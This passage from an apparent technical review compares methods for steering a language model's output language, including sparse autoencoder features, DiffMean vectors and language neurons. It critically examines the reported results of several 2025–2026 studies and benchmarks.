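1. The encoder turns $h$ into a sparse code, $z = \mathrm{Enc}(h)$.
2. The researchers change the code, for instance by adding a vector $w$ with strength $\alpha$, so that $z' = z + \alpha w$.
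3. The decoder turns the new code back into a residual vector, $\mathrm{Dec}(z')$.
4. They add back what the SAE had failed to reconstruct in the first place:

$$\tilde h = \mathrm{Dec}(z') + \big(h - \mathrm{Dec}(z)\big)$$

In a two-dimensional example, the residual stream $h$ is (1.0, 2.0) and the SAE reconstructs it as (0.9, 1.8), leaving an error of (0.1, 0.2). Raising the activation of a Japanese feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) by 5 changes the decoder's output to (3.9, 5.8), and adding the error gives (4.0, 6.0). Without the error term, the model would continue from (0.9, 1.8) instead of $h$ even when no feature was changed.

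The result is exactly $h$ plus five times the feature's direction. The decoder is linear apart from a constant that cancels, so if the change to the code is the same at every token, the four steps add one fixed vector to the residual stream, as DiffMean does, and the SAE only determines which vector. Overwriting or multiplying a feature instead makes the change depend on how active the feature already was.

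If $w$ is the difference between the average codes of the target language and the others, with every feature included, decoding it gives the difference between the average reconstructions. This is ordinary DiffMean minus the part the SAE fails to reconstruct, so there is no reason to expect it to do better than DiffMean unless that part was harmful.

### One feature at one layer

In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) steered Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B by changing a single feature at one layer. They took the features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs with 16,384 features per layer. For Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and French, they compared each feature's average activation on 1,000 sentences with its average on the English translations. They kept the three features with the largest differences and added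 one feature's difference to its activation.

They then gave the model 500 unfinished English prompts and used FastText to identify the language of each continuation. To check the meaning, they used LaBSE, a model that gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors in any language, and measured how close the continuation was to the prompt. Outputs in the wrong language got a similarity of zero. For comparison, they asked the instruction-tuned version of the larger model to generate in the target language:

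| | Chinese | Japanese | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In target language, one feature | 97.8% | 93.8% | 88.8% | 85.2% |
| In target language, prompt | 35.6% | 59.8% | 78.6% | 62.6% |
| Similarity, one feature | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Similarity, prompt | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

Two of these results are higher than the success rate of up to 90% given in the abstract. The results are somewhat optimistic, because Chou and colleagues tried three features at each layer and reported the best one on the same prompts they used to choose it. The prompt baseline also looks weak, since the instruction came before an unfinished English sentence, which a model can reasonably finish in English.

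Two English continuations of the same prompt had a similarity of 0.46, so Chou and colleagues argue that steering preserves meaning about as well as generating again in English. Outputs in the wrong language count as zero, which complicates the comparison with prompting. Dividing each similarity by the share of outputs in the right language gives the average for successful outputs alone, if both figures come from the same outputs. This average is 0.46 to 0.52 for steering and 0.74 to 0.78 for prompting. Prompting failed more often, but its successful outputs stayed much closer to the prompt, perhaps because the model sometimes translated it.

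The similarity score is also a loose test. For "A just society should provide", a French output began "for la justice sociale doit assurer la protection" ("for social justice must ensure the protection"), which is on topic but does not form a coherent sentence.

Steering in early layers of the 9-billion-parameter model had little effect. For Spanish and French, meaning was best preserved in layers 29 to 36 of 42. The effect increased sharply at layers 23 and 29, where the attention blocks also wrote strongly in the direction of the language features. At layer 29, one attention head contributed more than any other for all four languages. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and they did not switch that head off to test whether the language features depend on it.

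### Removing features tied to one language

The opposite test is to remove a feature and see which language suffers. If $\hat d$ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, the intervention subtracts everything that lies along it:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h - \hat d\,(\hat d^\top h)$$

In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Deng, Wan and colleagues used such an ablation. According to Wong and colleagues, they scored how strongly each feature is tied to one language and found that removing a language's features impaired that language but left others unaffected. Wong's group repeated the ablation in Llama-3.1-8B with features selected by a different method. Removing two features per layer, one layer at a time, clearly raised the loss on text in the corresponding language and hardly changed it on text in other languages. The main exception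 was English, where removing the features made almost no difference.

Deng and colleagues also used these features to improve steering vectors. In Wong and colleagues' translation test, this method scored slightly higher than plain DiffMean on Llama-3.1-8B (22.6 against 22.2) but far lower on both Gemma models.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa et al., 2025) adapts LAPE to SAE features. The SAEs read the output of each feed-forward block in Llama-3.2-1B rather than the residual stream. A language-specific feature must be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in one language, and less than half as often in every other language. Unlike the original method, which selects a fixed 1%, this one can select any number of features. It selected 540 out of about two million for 15 languages, mostly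 in the middle and late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle layers.

To steer the model, they add all of a language's features at once in several layers, scaling each in proportion to its highest activation on the multilingual text. They report that suppressing the features raised perplexity mainly for the intended language, and that activating them could shift the output towards it. Counting each language's active features also identified the language of a text about as well as FastText.

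They had a language model describe what activates each feature. It described one feature they assigned to English as responding to conversation and storytelling, and another as responding to numbers, dates and names in factual writing. If these descriptions are accurate, some features respond to particular kinds of English text, so a language's features may be a collection of narrower concepts, with no single feature for the whole language.

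### Finding features from text in one language

Chou's and Andrylie's groups needed text in several languages to find their features, but LangFIR, the method of Wong and colleagues, needs text only in the target language. It compares that text with sequences of tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. Features that respond to punctuation or spacing should be active on both, while features tied to the language should be active only on the real sentences. LangFIR therefore keeps the features that are active somewhere in every target-language sentence, except those that are also active somewhere in every random sequence.

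When Wong and colleagues used 100 sentences, fewer than five features per language remained in the layer they examined in Llama-3.1-8B. Except for English, the strongest feature for each language was active on that language and close to zero on the other four they checked. They suggest that English is entangled with general concepts in these models. The filter may contribute to this exception, because the vocabulary presumably contains many English words. A random sequence will usually include a few, and one is enough to activate an English feature, which the filter then discards. The filter also cannot separate language from script, since it would keep a feature that responds only to Chinese characters.

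For steering, they add up the directions of the selected features, weighted by average activation. These are the scores on the translation test:

| Model | Prompt only | DiffMean | DiffMean on SAE features | LangFIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.2 | 15.3 | 14.7 | 15.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35.5 | 23.9 | 23.2 | 26.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7 | 22.2 | 4.7 | 23.4 |

LangFIR scores highest on average among the steering methods, but on the smallest model it leads DiffMean by only 0.2 points. The claimed improvement of up to 4.7 times is relative to the best other method that also uses text in one language, which scored 3.3 on that model. Naming the language in the prompt worked better than any of these methods.

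DiffMean on SAE features did almost as well as plain DiffMean on the Gemma models, as the algebra predicts when reconstruction is good. On Llama it nearly failed, so these SAEs may lose or distort much of the average difference between languages. When Wong and colleagues skipped the selection filter, the share of Llama's outputs in the right language fell by a factor of about 18.

In another test, the models received an English passage and an English question and had to answer in another language. LangFIR averaged 19.4 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, compared with 18.9 for DiffMean and 10.8 for prompting. The prompted models almost always answered in English. The unmodified models scored 13.2 with no instruction, so outscoring prompting is weak evidence that a steering method helps on this test. Half of the eight steering methods did no better than the unmodified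 models.

LangFIR's practical advantage is that it needs little text. Even ten sentences were enough for comparable steering on Llama. This does not count the text needed to train the SAE, which users would have to do themselves if their model has no public one. Wong's group produced all the scores, including those for the rival methods, and tuned the settings on four of the twelve languages.

### SAEs trained on several languages

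Researchers train many public SAEs mostly on English text, which may leave too few features for other languages. *Multilingual Steering by Design* tests this by training two sets of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, one on English Wikipedia and one on Wikipedia in 21 languages, with the same design and amount of training. The models then had to translate English sentences. The instruction was in one language, and the steering vector pushed towards another. For Llama, the table gives the percentage of outputs in the steered language and their translation quality on spBLEU, a variant of BLEU that works for any script:

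| Layer | Language, multilingual SAE | Language, English SAE | spBLEU, multilingual SAE | spBLEU, English SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54.2 | 68.8 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| 13 | 58.2 | 62.1 | 16.1 | 12.2 |
| 15 | 57.0 | 60.9 | 22.5 | 21.0 |
| 19 | 24.1 | 21.3 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| 25 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 12.1 |

Multilingual training improved the translations at four of the five layers, but the English SAEs switched the language more often at four of the five. On Gemma at layer 14, the two were nearly equal, with 54.4% and 52.2% of outputs in the steered language and spBLEU scores of 24.8 and 24.9. The paper's conclusion that multilingual SAEs are consistently better on both language and quality is therefore too strong.

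The table also shows that steering at layer 6 changed the language but ruined the translation, while steering at layer 19 gave good translations but seldom changed the language. (The spBLEU of 23 probably covers only outputs in the right language, since a score that high would be implausible if three quarters of the outputs counted as failures.) The strength was 5 for Llama and 100 for Gemma at every layer, so a poor result may come from the wrong strength for that layer.

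The study also proposes a rule for choosing the layer in advance. At each layer, it correlates the DiffMean vectors of all 21 languages with one another and computes how much of the variation lies along a single axis. It recommends the layers where this share is about one half, on the theory that these layers balance what languages have in common against what separates them. The rule selects layers 13 to 15 in Llama and layers 14 and 23 in Gemma. Layer 15 offers the best compromise in the table for Llama, but steering Gemma at layer 23 produced the right language in only 24.3% of translations, less than half the rate at layer 14.

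The explanation for the rule is also doubtful. Each vector is one language's average minus the average of the rest, so with equal amounts of text the 21 vectors add up to zero and cannot all point the same way. A dominant axis more likely reflects one large contrast, such as English against everything else. The rule may still be useful, but its support comes from one team's test of five layers in each of two models.

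Steering with Llama Scope, an existing public collection of SAEs, failed in this study, with at most 2.4% of translations in the steered language at any layer. The team's own English-only SAEs steered the same model well, which weakens the paper's suggestion that English-heavy training data are partly to blame. Wong and colleagues got their best Llama results from a few selected Llama Scope features, so the collection evidently contains usable language features. Steering failed in both studies when it used the average difference over all of the collection's features. The steering results also lack a comparison with plain DiffMean in the residual stream, so they do not show that an SAE was needed.

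### Changing the default language

Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) designed Neural FOXP2 to make Hindi or Spanish the language that LLaMA-3 8B starts in when the prompt gives no clear instruction, rather than to force one answer. Their measure is the total probability of target-language tokens minus that of English tokens over the first three steps of generation.

They first train SAEs and select features that are more active on Hindi sentences than on English ones with the same meaning, and that also raise the probability of Hindi tokens when increased slightly. This is stricter than LAPE or Chou and colleagues' difference, which only measure activity. They then record how the selected features change between each English sentence and its Hindi counterpart, and use a singular value decomposition to find the few combinations of features that account for most of the change, which is why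 the edit is called "low-rank". Finally, in a band of early to middle layers, they push the features along those combinations and subtract part of the features' typical pattern under English output.

The reported effect is large. For Hindi, the probability difference rises from −0.55 to 0.30, and the language classifier score rises from 0.12 to 0.81. Spanish improves almost as much. The same edit on randomly chosen features raises the Hindi classifier score only to 0.16. The selected features without the low-rank step give a Hindi classifier score of 0.58, and the low-rank directions over all features give 0.56, so the two parts seem to complement each other.

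The evidence for these claims is thin. According to the abstract, the method improves translation, question answering, inference and summarisation, but the table of results gives a change in task performance of −0.01. An instruction to answer in Hindi raises the classifier score only to 0.36, which is surprisingly low, given that in Kojima and colleagues' test the older Llama-2-7b nearly always answered in German when asked. The results section does not give the number of prompts, and it partly describes what the method "is expected to" achieve. The published formula also omits the step that adds back the reconstruction error, so as written, the edit would disturb the model even at zero strength. Until another group replicates the results, Neural FOXP2 is best treated as a proposal.

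### Neurons, features and directions

These methods make different assumptions about what carries the language, but they all end up changing the same residual vector:

| Intervention | What it adds to the residual stream | Same at every token? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding to a neuron | The neuron's row of the down matrix | No, it depends on $u_j$ |
| Overwriting a residual-stream dimension | A shift along one coordinate | No, it depends on the old value |
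| Adding to an SAE feature | The feature's decoder direction | Yes |
| Adding a DiffMean vector | A direction over all dimensions | Yes |

Successfully switching the output language with one kind of representation does not rule out the others. A sparse feature's direction is usually spread over the whole residual stream, so a sparse feature and a dense direction can describe the same vector. The small gap between LangFIR and DiffMean would make sense if their vectors were similar, which would be easy to check by measuring the angle between them.

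The best-supported claim about steering language with SAEs is that one feature can be enough. Chou and colleagues found this in Gemma 2. Wong and colleagues found that a single feature already did well in Llama-3.1-8B, using different SAEs, a different way of selecting features and a harder task.

The idea of dedicated language units fits English least well. LAPE selects few English neurons in most models, and removing LangFIR's English features has almost no effect, although Andrylie and colleagues did find English features in a smaller Llama model. A model trained mostly on English may produce it by default. SAE features would represent this default poorly, because their activations cannot be negative and there may be no positive signal for English. A DiffMean vector can still represent English as the direction away from the other languages.

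## How well the methods set the language, and what happens to the answers

Most groups that proposed a steering method tested it on their own models, languages and prompts, so their success rates are hard to compare. In January 2026, *CLaS-Bench* compared six steering methods and two kinds of prompt on a common test. Adding a DiffMean vector to the residual stream did best on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, well ahead of telling the model which language to use, but telling the model did best on the other model in the study. It is less clear whether steering makes the answers better or worse, and the studies that measured this used very different designs.

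### What the benchmark measures

The test has 70 open-ended questions from the Vicuna set in 32 languages. One is about the basics of quantum computing, and another has the model introduce itself as a medieval knight at a royal banquet. Google Translate translated the questions, and native speakers corrected the translations. For each target language, the model receives every question in every language, 2,240 in all, and should always answer in the target language. Of these, 70 are already in the target language, so a model that is unaffected by the steering and answers in the language of the question still gets 3.1% right.

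FastText identifies the language of each answer. A second model, Qwen3-8B, then rates the answer 0 if it is unrelated or gibberish, 1 if it is partly useful and 2 if it is relevant and coherent, with instructions to ignore the language. If $F$ is the share of answers in the target language and $R$ is the average rating divided by two, the language steering score is their harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{2FR}{F+R}$$

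The score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of answers in the right language and their relevance out of 100. With 95% of answers in the right language and a relevance of 50, the score is 2 × 95 × 50 / 145, or about 66, while an ordinary average would give 72.5. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower value, which matters most when a method produces fluent-looking nonsense. On Aya-Expanse-8B, the neuron method put 99.5% of answers into Swahili, but their relevance was only 14.2, so the score is 24.8. A test with FastText alone would have given an almost perfect result because FastText only identifies the language.

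The score can still be too high, because $R$ covers all answers, including those in the wrong language. If half the answers were Swahili gibberish and the other half good English, $F$ and $R$ would both be 0.5 and the score would be 50, although no answer would be usable. Counting only answers that are both relevant and in the right language would be stricter.

### Results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

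| Method | In target language | Relevance | Published score | Mean of 32 language scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 | 81.9 |
| LAPE neurons | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 77.9 |
| Prompt in English | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 | 63.7 |
| Prompt in target language | 53.5 | 90.4 | 67.3 | 65.4 |
| Linear probe | 34.0 | 85.2 | 48.6 | 41.5 |
| DiffMean on SAE features | 29.5 | 74.3 | 42.3 | 37.6 |
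| LDA | 13.9 | 79.3 | 23.6 | 21.0 |
| PCA | 48.6 | 8.9 | 15.1 | 14.1 |

The published averages are the harmonic means of the two overall percentages. The last column averages the scores of the 32 languages directly, which lowers every figure and swaps the two prompts in the ranking but doesn't otherwise change the order.

DiffMean has the highest score in 19 languages and ties for first in Indonesian. The neuron method beats it in eight, including English, German and Hindi. Danish and Norwegian account for more than two fifths of DiffMean's total lead over the neuron method. With Danish as the target, 38% of the neuron method's answers were in Danish, compared with 93% of DiffMean's. Danish shares most of its neurons with Norwegian and Swedish, so raising their activations probably makes those languages more likely too.

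Besides the SAE variant, three methods are at the lower end, and all three come from statistics. A linear probe is a classifier trained to recognise the target language, and its weights serve as the steering vector. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds the direction that best separates the target language from the others relative to the spread within each language. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which activations on the target language vary most, and the intervention amplifies the part of the current activation vector that lies along them.

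Probes steer badly even though they recognise languages with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards. *CLaS-Bench* suggests overfitting, but a direction that separates languages well can also be a poor one for steering. Suppose activations have two dimensions. Japanese text averages (10, 1) and other text (0, 0), both with a standard deviation of 10 in the first dimension and 0.1 in the second. The second dimension identifies Japanese almost perfectly, so LDA gives the direction (0.1, 100). Moving a vector 5 units from (0, 0) in that direction takes it to about (0, 5), where there is no Japanese text. Moving it 5 units along the difference of the averages takes it to about (5, 0.5), halfway to the Japanese average.

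PCA subtracts the language's average activation, which DiffMean uses to identify the language, before it looks for directions. The directions it finds therefore capture only variation within the language. The PCA intervention mostly ruined the text, and FastText classified nearly half of the ruined text as the target language.

### Where prompting wins

The better of the two prompts beats DiffMean in six languages. The table shows five of them, with three other languages for contrast. Each cell gives the percentage in the target language, the relevance and the score.

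| Target language | Prompt in English | DiffMean |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 95.8 / 74.5 / **83.8** | 51.7 / 48.0 / 49.8 |
| Georgian | 91.9 / 71.2 / **80.3** | 21.3 / 71.9 / 32.9 |
| Maltese | 94.8 / 53.8 / **68.7** | 8.7 / 72.9 / 15.6 |
| Kazakh | 75.2 / 55.3 / **63.7** | 32.3 / 60.7 / 42.1 |
| Tibetan | 64.6 / 22.6 / **33.5** | 4.5 / 79.1 / 8.5 |
| Russian | 41.3 / 94.3 / 57.4 | 99.2 / 94.8 / **97.0** |
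| Korean | 27.7 / 93.2 / 42.7 | 99.5 / 81.8 / **89.8** |
| English | 3.7 / 92.6 / 7.1 | 96.3 / 95.4 / **95.9** |

Steering fails here for languages that are rare on the web, including some that the model can write. The model largely cannot write Tibetan, since even its prompted answers have a relevance of 22.6, but it can write Georgian and Swahili. When it was prompted for Swahili, the answers that came out in Swahili had an average relevance of at least 73, even assuming that those in other languages were all perfect. Neither the DiffMean vector nor the neurons reliably get the model to write Swahili this usable.

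DiffMean's score of 49.8 for Swahili may also overstate its performance. About 48% of the answers stayed in other languages. If those answers were as relevant as ordinary ones, at around 95, they would account for nearly all of the overall relevance score of 48, and the Swahili answers would have almost no relevance. This possibility can't be ruled out from the published averages. The benchmark used the same layer and strength for every language, so some of these languages might do better with their own settings.

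### The weak prompts

The score of 7.1 for English is hardly better than doing nothing. In the published example, a Russian question about critical thinking ends with the instruction "Respond in English", and the model answers in Russian. But the same model followed the instruction 96% of the time when it named Swahili, so the model evidently processes the instruction. Compliance was lowest for English, Persian, Korean and Japanese and highest for languages in which the model performs poorly. The benchmark does not explain this odd pattern.

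The 3.7% result does not establish the limit of prompting, because the benchmark tried only one wording in each language and put the instruction after the question. Putting it first, or in the system message that sets a chat model's general behaviour, might work much better. The comparison does not depend on the English result, however, because leaving English out raises the mean score of the English prompts only from 63.7 to 65.5.

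Aya-Expanse-8B, which its developers built for multilingual use, changes the picture much more:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 63.7 | 90.2 |
| Prompt in target language | 65.4 | 88.9 |
| LAPE neurons | 77.9 | 84.2 |
| DiffMean | 81.9 | 83.1 |
| Linear probe | 41.5 | 15.0 |

(Both columns average the language scores directly. The published averages for Llama are calculated differently, so they are not comparable with those for Aya.) DiffMean scores about the same on the two models, while prompting scores more than 20 points higher on Aya and takes the lead. With English as the target, its score rises from 3.7% to 89.1%. The benefit of steering therefore depends mainly on how badly the model follows a plain instruction. The abstract's statement that DiffMean consistently outperforms all other methods holds only for Llama, and even there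 with many exceptions.

### Settings, data and SAE layers

The benchmark reports each steering method at its best layer and strength, and it describes no separate set of questions for choosing them. This favours steering over the prompts, which had no such settings to tune. The advantage is probably small for DiffMean on Llama. Its final setting was layer 20 with a strength of 5, but a strength of 1 in early layers also scored above 80, so the result does not depend on a single setting. On Aya the best setting was quite different, at layer 4 with a strength of 10, so a user with a new model would have to search again.

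The methods also had unequal amounts of data. DiffMean and LAPE used 10 million tokens per language. PCA and LDA used less, 500,000 and 100,000 tokens, because they need a covariance matrix. The probes had 100,000 samples for each side of the classification. LDA might do better with more text, since the covariance matrix for a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries, which is a lot to estimate from 100,000 tokens.

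SAE steering was also at a disadvantage because the public SAEs covered only layers 4, 12, 18, 20 and 25. The strength used at layer 25 is unclear, since the text gives 15 as the best value but the list of final settings gives 5. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) conclude that the 42-point gap shows that one complete procedure did better than another, and cannot be attributed to the SAE itself. Running both versions at layer 20, where an SAE was available, would have been a closer comparison. The SAE version also used the average difference over all features, a method that had also nearly failed on Llama in Wong and colleagues' tests.

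### Why DiffMean lost in 2025 and won in 2026

In the forcing test by Gurgurov and colleagues, adding average activations to neurons beat DiffMean. This is compatible with the benchmark's result because the forcing test probably applied DiffMean only to the selected neurons, while the benchmark adds a vector with a tuned strength to all 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream at one layer. As written, the benchmark's formula also subtracts the average for the source language, which would give each language pair its own vector and help remove the language of the question.

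The older test also put six short questions to the base model, while the benchmark put 70 longer ones to the instruction-tuned version. The neuron method produced 55.4% of answers in the target language in the older test and 80.2% in the benchmark, a bigger change than any difference between neurons and DiffMean within one test. On Aya, neurons again put more answers in the target language than DiffMean, 91.3% against 80.7%. DiffMean in the residual stream seems simpler than neuron steering and about as good, though which method does better depends on the model.

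### When the prompt already names the language

People mostly use instruction-tuned models and tell them which language to use. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, tested whether intervening on language neurons helps in that situation. They asked two sizes of Llama-2-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and BLOOMZ (an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM) to answer general questions and summarise news articles in six languages. Every prompt was in English and named the output language. They used Kojima and colleagues' replacement method, which sets the activations of 2,000 neurons to their medians on target-language text.

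On average, they report, this cut the share of answers in the wrong language by only 0.83% and raised task performance by 0.1%. They measured performance with ROUGE-L, which compares the wording of an answer with that of a reference answer. The averages hide large differences, as these percentages of answers in the wrong language show:

| Model | Task | Language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
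| BLOOMZ | Questions | Japanese | 72 | 25 |
| BLOOMZ | Summaries | Japanese | 85 | 46 |
| BLOOMZ | Summaries | Indonesian | 13 | 34 |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | Questions | Chinese | 43 | 30 |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | Summaries | Japanese | 100 | 98 |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | Summaries | Chinese | 18 | 31 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Questions | Japanese | 7 | 2 |

The 48 changes in the full table average a reduction of about 2.5 points, three times the stated figure. But two results for BLOOMZ on Japanese account for 86 of the 122 points in total, and without them the average reduction is 0.8. The intervention made results worse in 13 of the 48 cases. The conclusion that the benefit is small and unreliable therefore still holds.

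This is only partly because there was little to fix. Llama-3-8B-Instruct used the wrong language in at most 14% of its answers. But Llama-2-Chat 7B wrote all of its Japanese, Chinese and Hindi summaries in the wrong language, and the intervention corrected at most 2% of them.

Xie and colleagues examined the 20 most likely tokens at each step to see why the output could stay in the original language. The intervention usually moved target-language tokens up the list without bringing one to the top. For example, if the most likely Japanese token rises from 5% to 35% while an English one still has 40%, the text stays English, because the model in this study always picked the most likely token. Random sampling would produce Japanese more often, but it would also mix languages.

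They also argue that the neurons affect the content of an answer as well as its language. Measured by BLEURT, a learned metric of similarity in meaning, more than 90% of the answers changed substantially. For Japanese questions, though, most of these changes made the answer neither clearly better nor clearly worse. Almost any disturbance makes a model generate different text, so the same measurement with random neurons would be needed to tie this effect to language neurons. The study also mainly tests replacement and does not cover language arithmetic, which did better in the forcing test.

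### Combining a prompt with an SAE feature

In an EACL workshop paper, *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit from steering a model that had also received an instruction. Like Chou and colleagues, they used single SAE features, but they scored each feature against the average of five other languages rather than against English alone.

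Starting from an empty prompt, the best features put up to 88% of texts in the right language. The team then repeated Kojima and colleagues' test of translating English into an unnamed language, and used a prompt that named the language as the baseline. These are averages over German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese:

| Model | Prompt, in language | Prompt, BLEU | Neurons, in language | Neurons, BLEU | SAE feature, in language | SAE feature, BLEU |
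|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98.4% | 30.9 | 5.2% | 0.9 | 95.8% | 9.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | 34.8 | 25.0% | 5.4 | 91.4% | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.8% | 30.7 | 45.0% | 11.2 | 90.6% | 14.8 |

The SAE features switched the language almost as often as the prompt did, and far more often than replacing neurons did. The SAE figures are somewhat optimistic because the team picked the best feature for each language using results from this same test, but the gap between the two methods is too wide for that to explain.

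Translation quality fell by half or more. The paper attributes this to the models continuing to write after finishing the translation. One output translates a sentence about a spacecraft into Japanese and then adds a passage about the Beijing Olympics. The explanation is plausible, because BLEU measures how much of the output matches the reference. If the translation makes up only a third of the output, every match rate falls to about a third of its value, and a score of 30 becomes about 10. But failing to stop is itself a defect, and some of the translations also contain errors. One German example keeps English word order, with "Auf Montag, Wissenschaftler … kündigten" where German requires "Am Montag kündigten Wissenschaftler".

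For a harder test, they gave Llama 3.1 8B an English passage and an English question and wanted the answer in another language. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were correct. There were 100 questions per language, and the last column counts only answers in the right language:

| Language | Method | In target language | Correct, of all answers | Correct, of those in target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
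| German | Steering | 38% | 27% | 71% |
| German | Prompt | 36% | 27% | 75% |
| German | Both | 84% | 60% | 71% |
| Spanish | Steering | 80% | 44% | 55% |
| Spanish | Prompt | 29% | 18% | 62% |
| Spanish | Both | 95% | 64% | 67% |
| Chinese | Steering | 82% | 46% | 58% |
| Chinese | Prompt | 20% | 13% | 65% |
| Chinese | Both | 96% | 55% | 57% |

Combining the methods produced far more answers in the right language than the better single method did for German, and somewhat more for Spanish and Chinese. This accounts for most of the rise in correct answers. Among answers in the right language, steered ones were correct slightly less often than prompted ones, but the seven-point gap in Chinese means little because the prompted figure rests on only 20 answers. The results do not show whether steering slightly reduces accuracy.

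This combination probably worked better than that of Xie and colleagues for two reasons. In the translation test, an SAE feature was a much stronger intervention than replaced neurons. The model was also a base version of Llama, not trained to follow instructions, so the prompt alone failed more often and left more failures for the feature to correct. Zwirner and colleagues attribute the prompt's weakness to the difficulty of the task, but the choice of model is at least as likely a cause. Testing an instruction-tuned model would better show how much ordinary users would benefit.

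### Can language neurons improve performance on a task?

A model that does a task well in English often does it worse in Hindi. If the Hindi neurons activate too weakly, raising their activations might close some of the gap. Mondal and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo after training them on English examples of the inference task XNLI and the question-answering task XQuAD.

They selected the neurons either with LAPE or by how often each exceeded a 90th-percentile threshold. (As printed, the formula compares each neuron with its own 90th percentile, which would give every neuron a relevance of 0.1, so they presumably used a percentile over many neurons.) Two models, two selection methods and three languages gave 12 results for each task. When they overwrote the neurons with their averages on the test language, XNLI accuracy fell by 2.4 points on average and rose in two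 of the 12 cases, by at most 0.4 points. On XQuAD, the share of exactly correct answers fell by about 9 points on average and rose in three cases. The best result was for Chinese in Llama, where the share rose from 56% to 61% with the percentile method but fell to 10% with LAPE.

Training the language neurons did not help either. The group used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, and restricted the changes in the feed-forward blocks to language neurons. For Llama on XNLI, accuracy in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu stayed within half a point of the ordinary result, whether the trained neurons belonged to English, the test language or both. Training random neurons worked about as well. But every version also trained the attention layers, which may have learned everything the task required, so this experiment is weak evidence about the neurons.

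Gurgurov and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion with language arithmetic. They added the average activations of one language's neurons to the base versions of the same two models, without training on any task, and tested translation, XQuAD, XNLI and Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test. They report gains of up to 10% on translation and "up to 10–20%" overall, with neutral effects for many language pairs. Raising the activations of the target language's own neurons usually helped. Raising those of a related language often did too, especially in translation and question answering, while results on XNLI and Belebele were mixed, with some losses. The paper shows heatmaps for selected settings but no overall averages, so the typical gain is hard to judge.

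They name three differences to explain why Mondal and colleagues saw no such benefit: more languages, addition instead of replacement, and no training on the task. The number of languages cannot explain why the results differ in a language both studies tested, such as Hindi. Addition is a better explanation, because it keeps the variation between tokens that overwriting removes. But neither group ran both operations on the same model for these tasks, so it remains unclear whether this explains the different results.

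The lack of task training also makes gains harder to interpret. A model trained on XNLI in English has already learned the task and the allowed answers, and reached 67% to 80% in the other languages before any intervention. An untrained base model has to infer both from the prompt, so raising the activations of some neurons may improve its score by making it answer in the expected form. Some results from Gurgurov and colleagues suggest this. Hindi and Urdu improved with the neurons of nearly every language, and several Romance and Germanic languages improved with Chinese or Tibetan ones. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the reason is neurons with several functions or overlap between languages. The gains could also be a general effect of disturbing the model, which adding equally large values to random neurons would test.

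The two studies tested different methods on different models. Overwriting language neurons did not help models that could already do the task, while adding to them sometimes helped models that could not. Trying addition on the models trained in English would show whether the method or the model explains the different results. The amplification study gives little reason to expect a large gain, since overwriting a language's own neurons with high values changed average accuracy by half a point or less on its three tasks.

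### Larger gains from SAE features

*Strengthening Target-Language Features* (Wang and Koehn, August 2026) reported much larger improvements. Wang and Koehn steered Gemma-3-12B-it, an instruction-tuned model, with the three SAE features whose activation differed most between the target language and the average of the others. They added the vector built from these features only once, after the last of the model's 48 layers and just before the model chose an answer. They set the strength for each language using separate validation questions. XCOPA asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, and PAWS-X asks whether two sentences mean the same.

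| Task | Number of options | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | 2 | 54.5% | 65.8% | 8.1 to 14.5 |
| XNLI | 3 | 45.6% | 49.8% | 1.7 to 6.4 |
| PAWS-X | 2 | 54.8% | 62.6% | 6.7 to 9.0 |

The statistics are careful, and the average gains are very unlikely to be due to chance. XCOPA scores rose in all nine languages, although Estonian gained only 1.5 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also improved, from 58.8% to 62.2%. However, the starting scores are suspicious, because guessing gives about 50% on XCOPA and 54.5% is very low for an instruction-tuned model of this size.

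The place of the intervention suggests what happened. After the last layer, only a rescaling and the unembedding matrix remain. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the directions that give the scores of two answer labels, their difference after steering is, up to a positive factor,

$$(w_A - w_B)\cdot(h + \alpha v) = (w_A - w_B)\cdot h + \alpha\,(w_A - w_B)\cdot v$$

The steering vector $v$ and the strength $\alpha$ are the same for every question in a language, so the last term is a constant. Steering here can therefore only shift the balance between the labels and cannot improve how the model processes the question.

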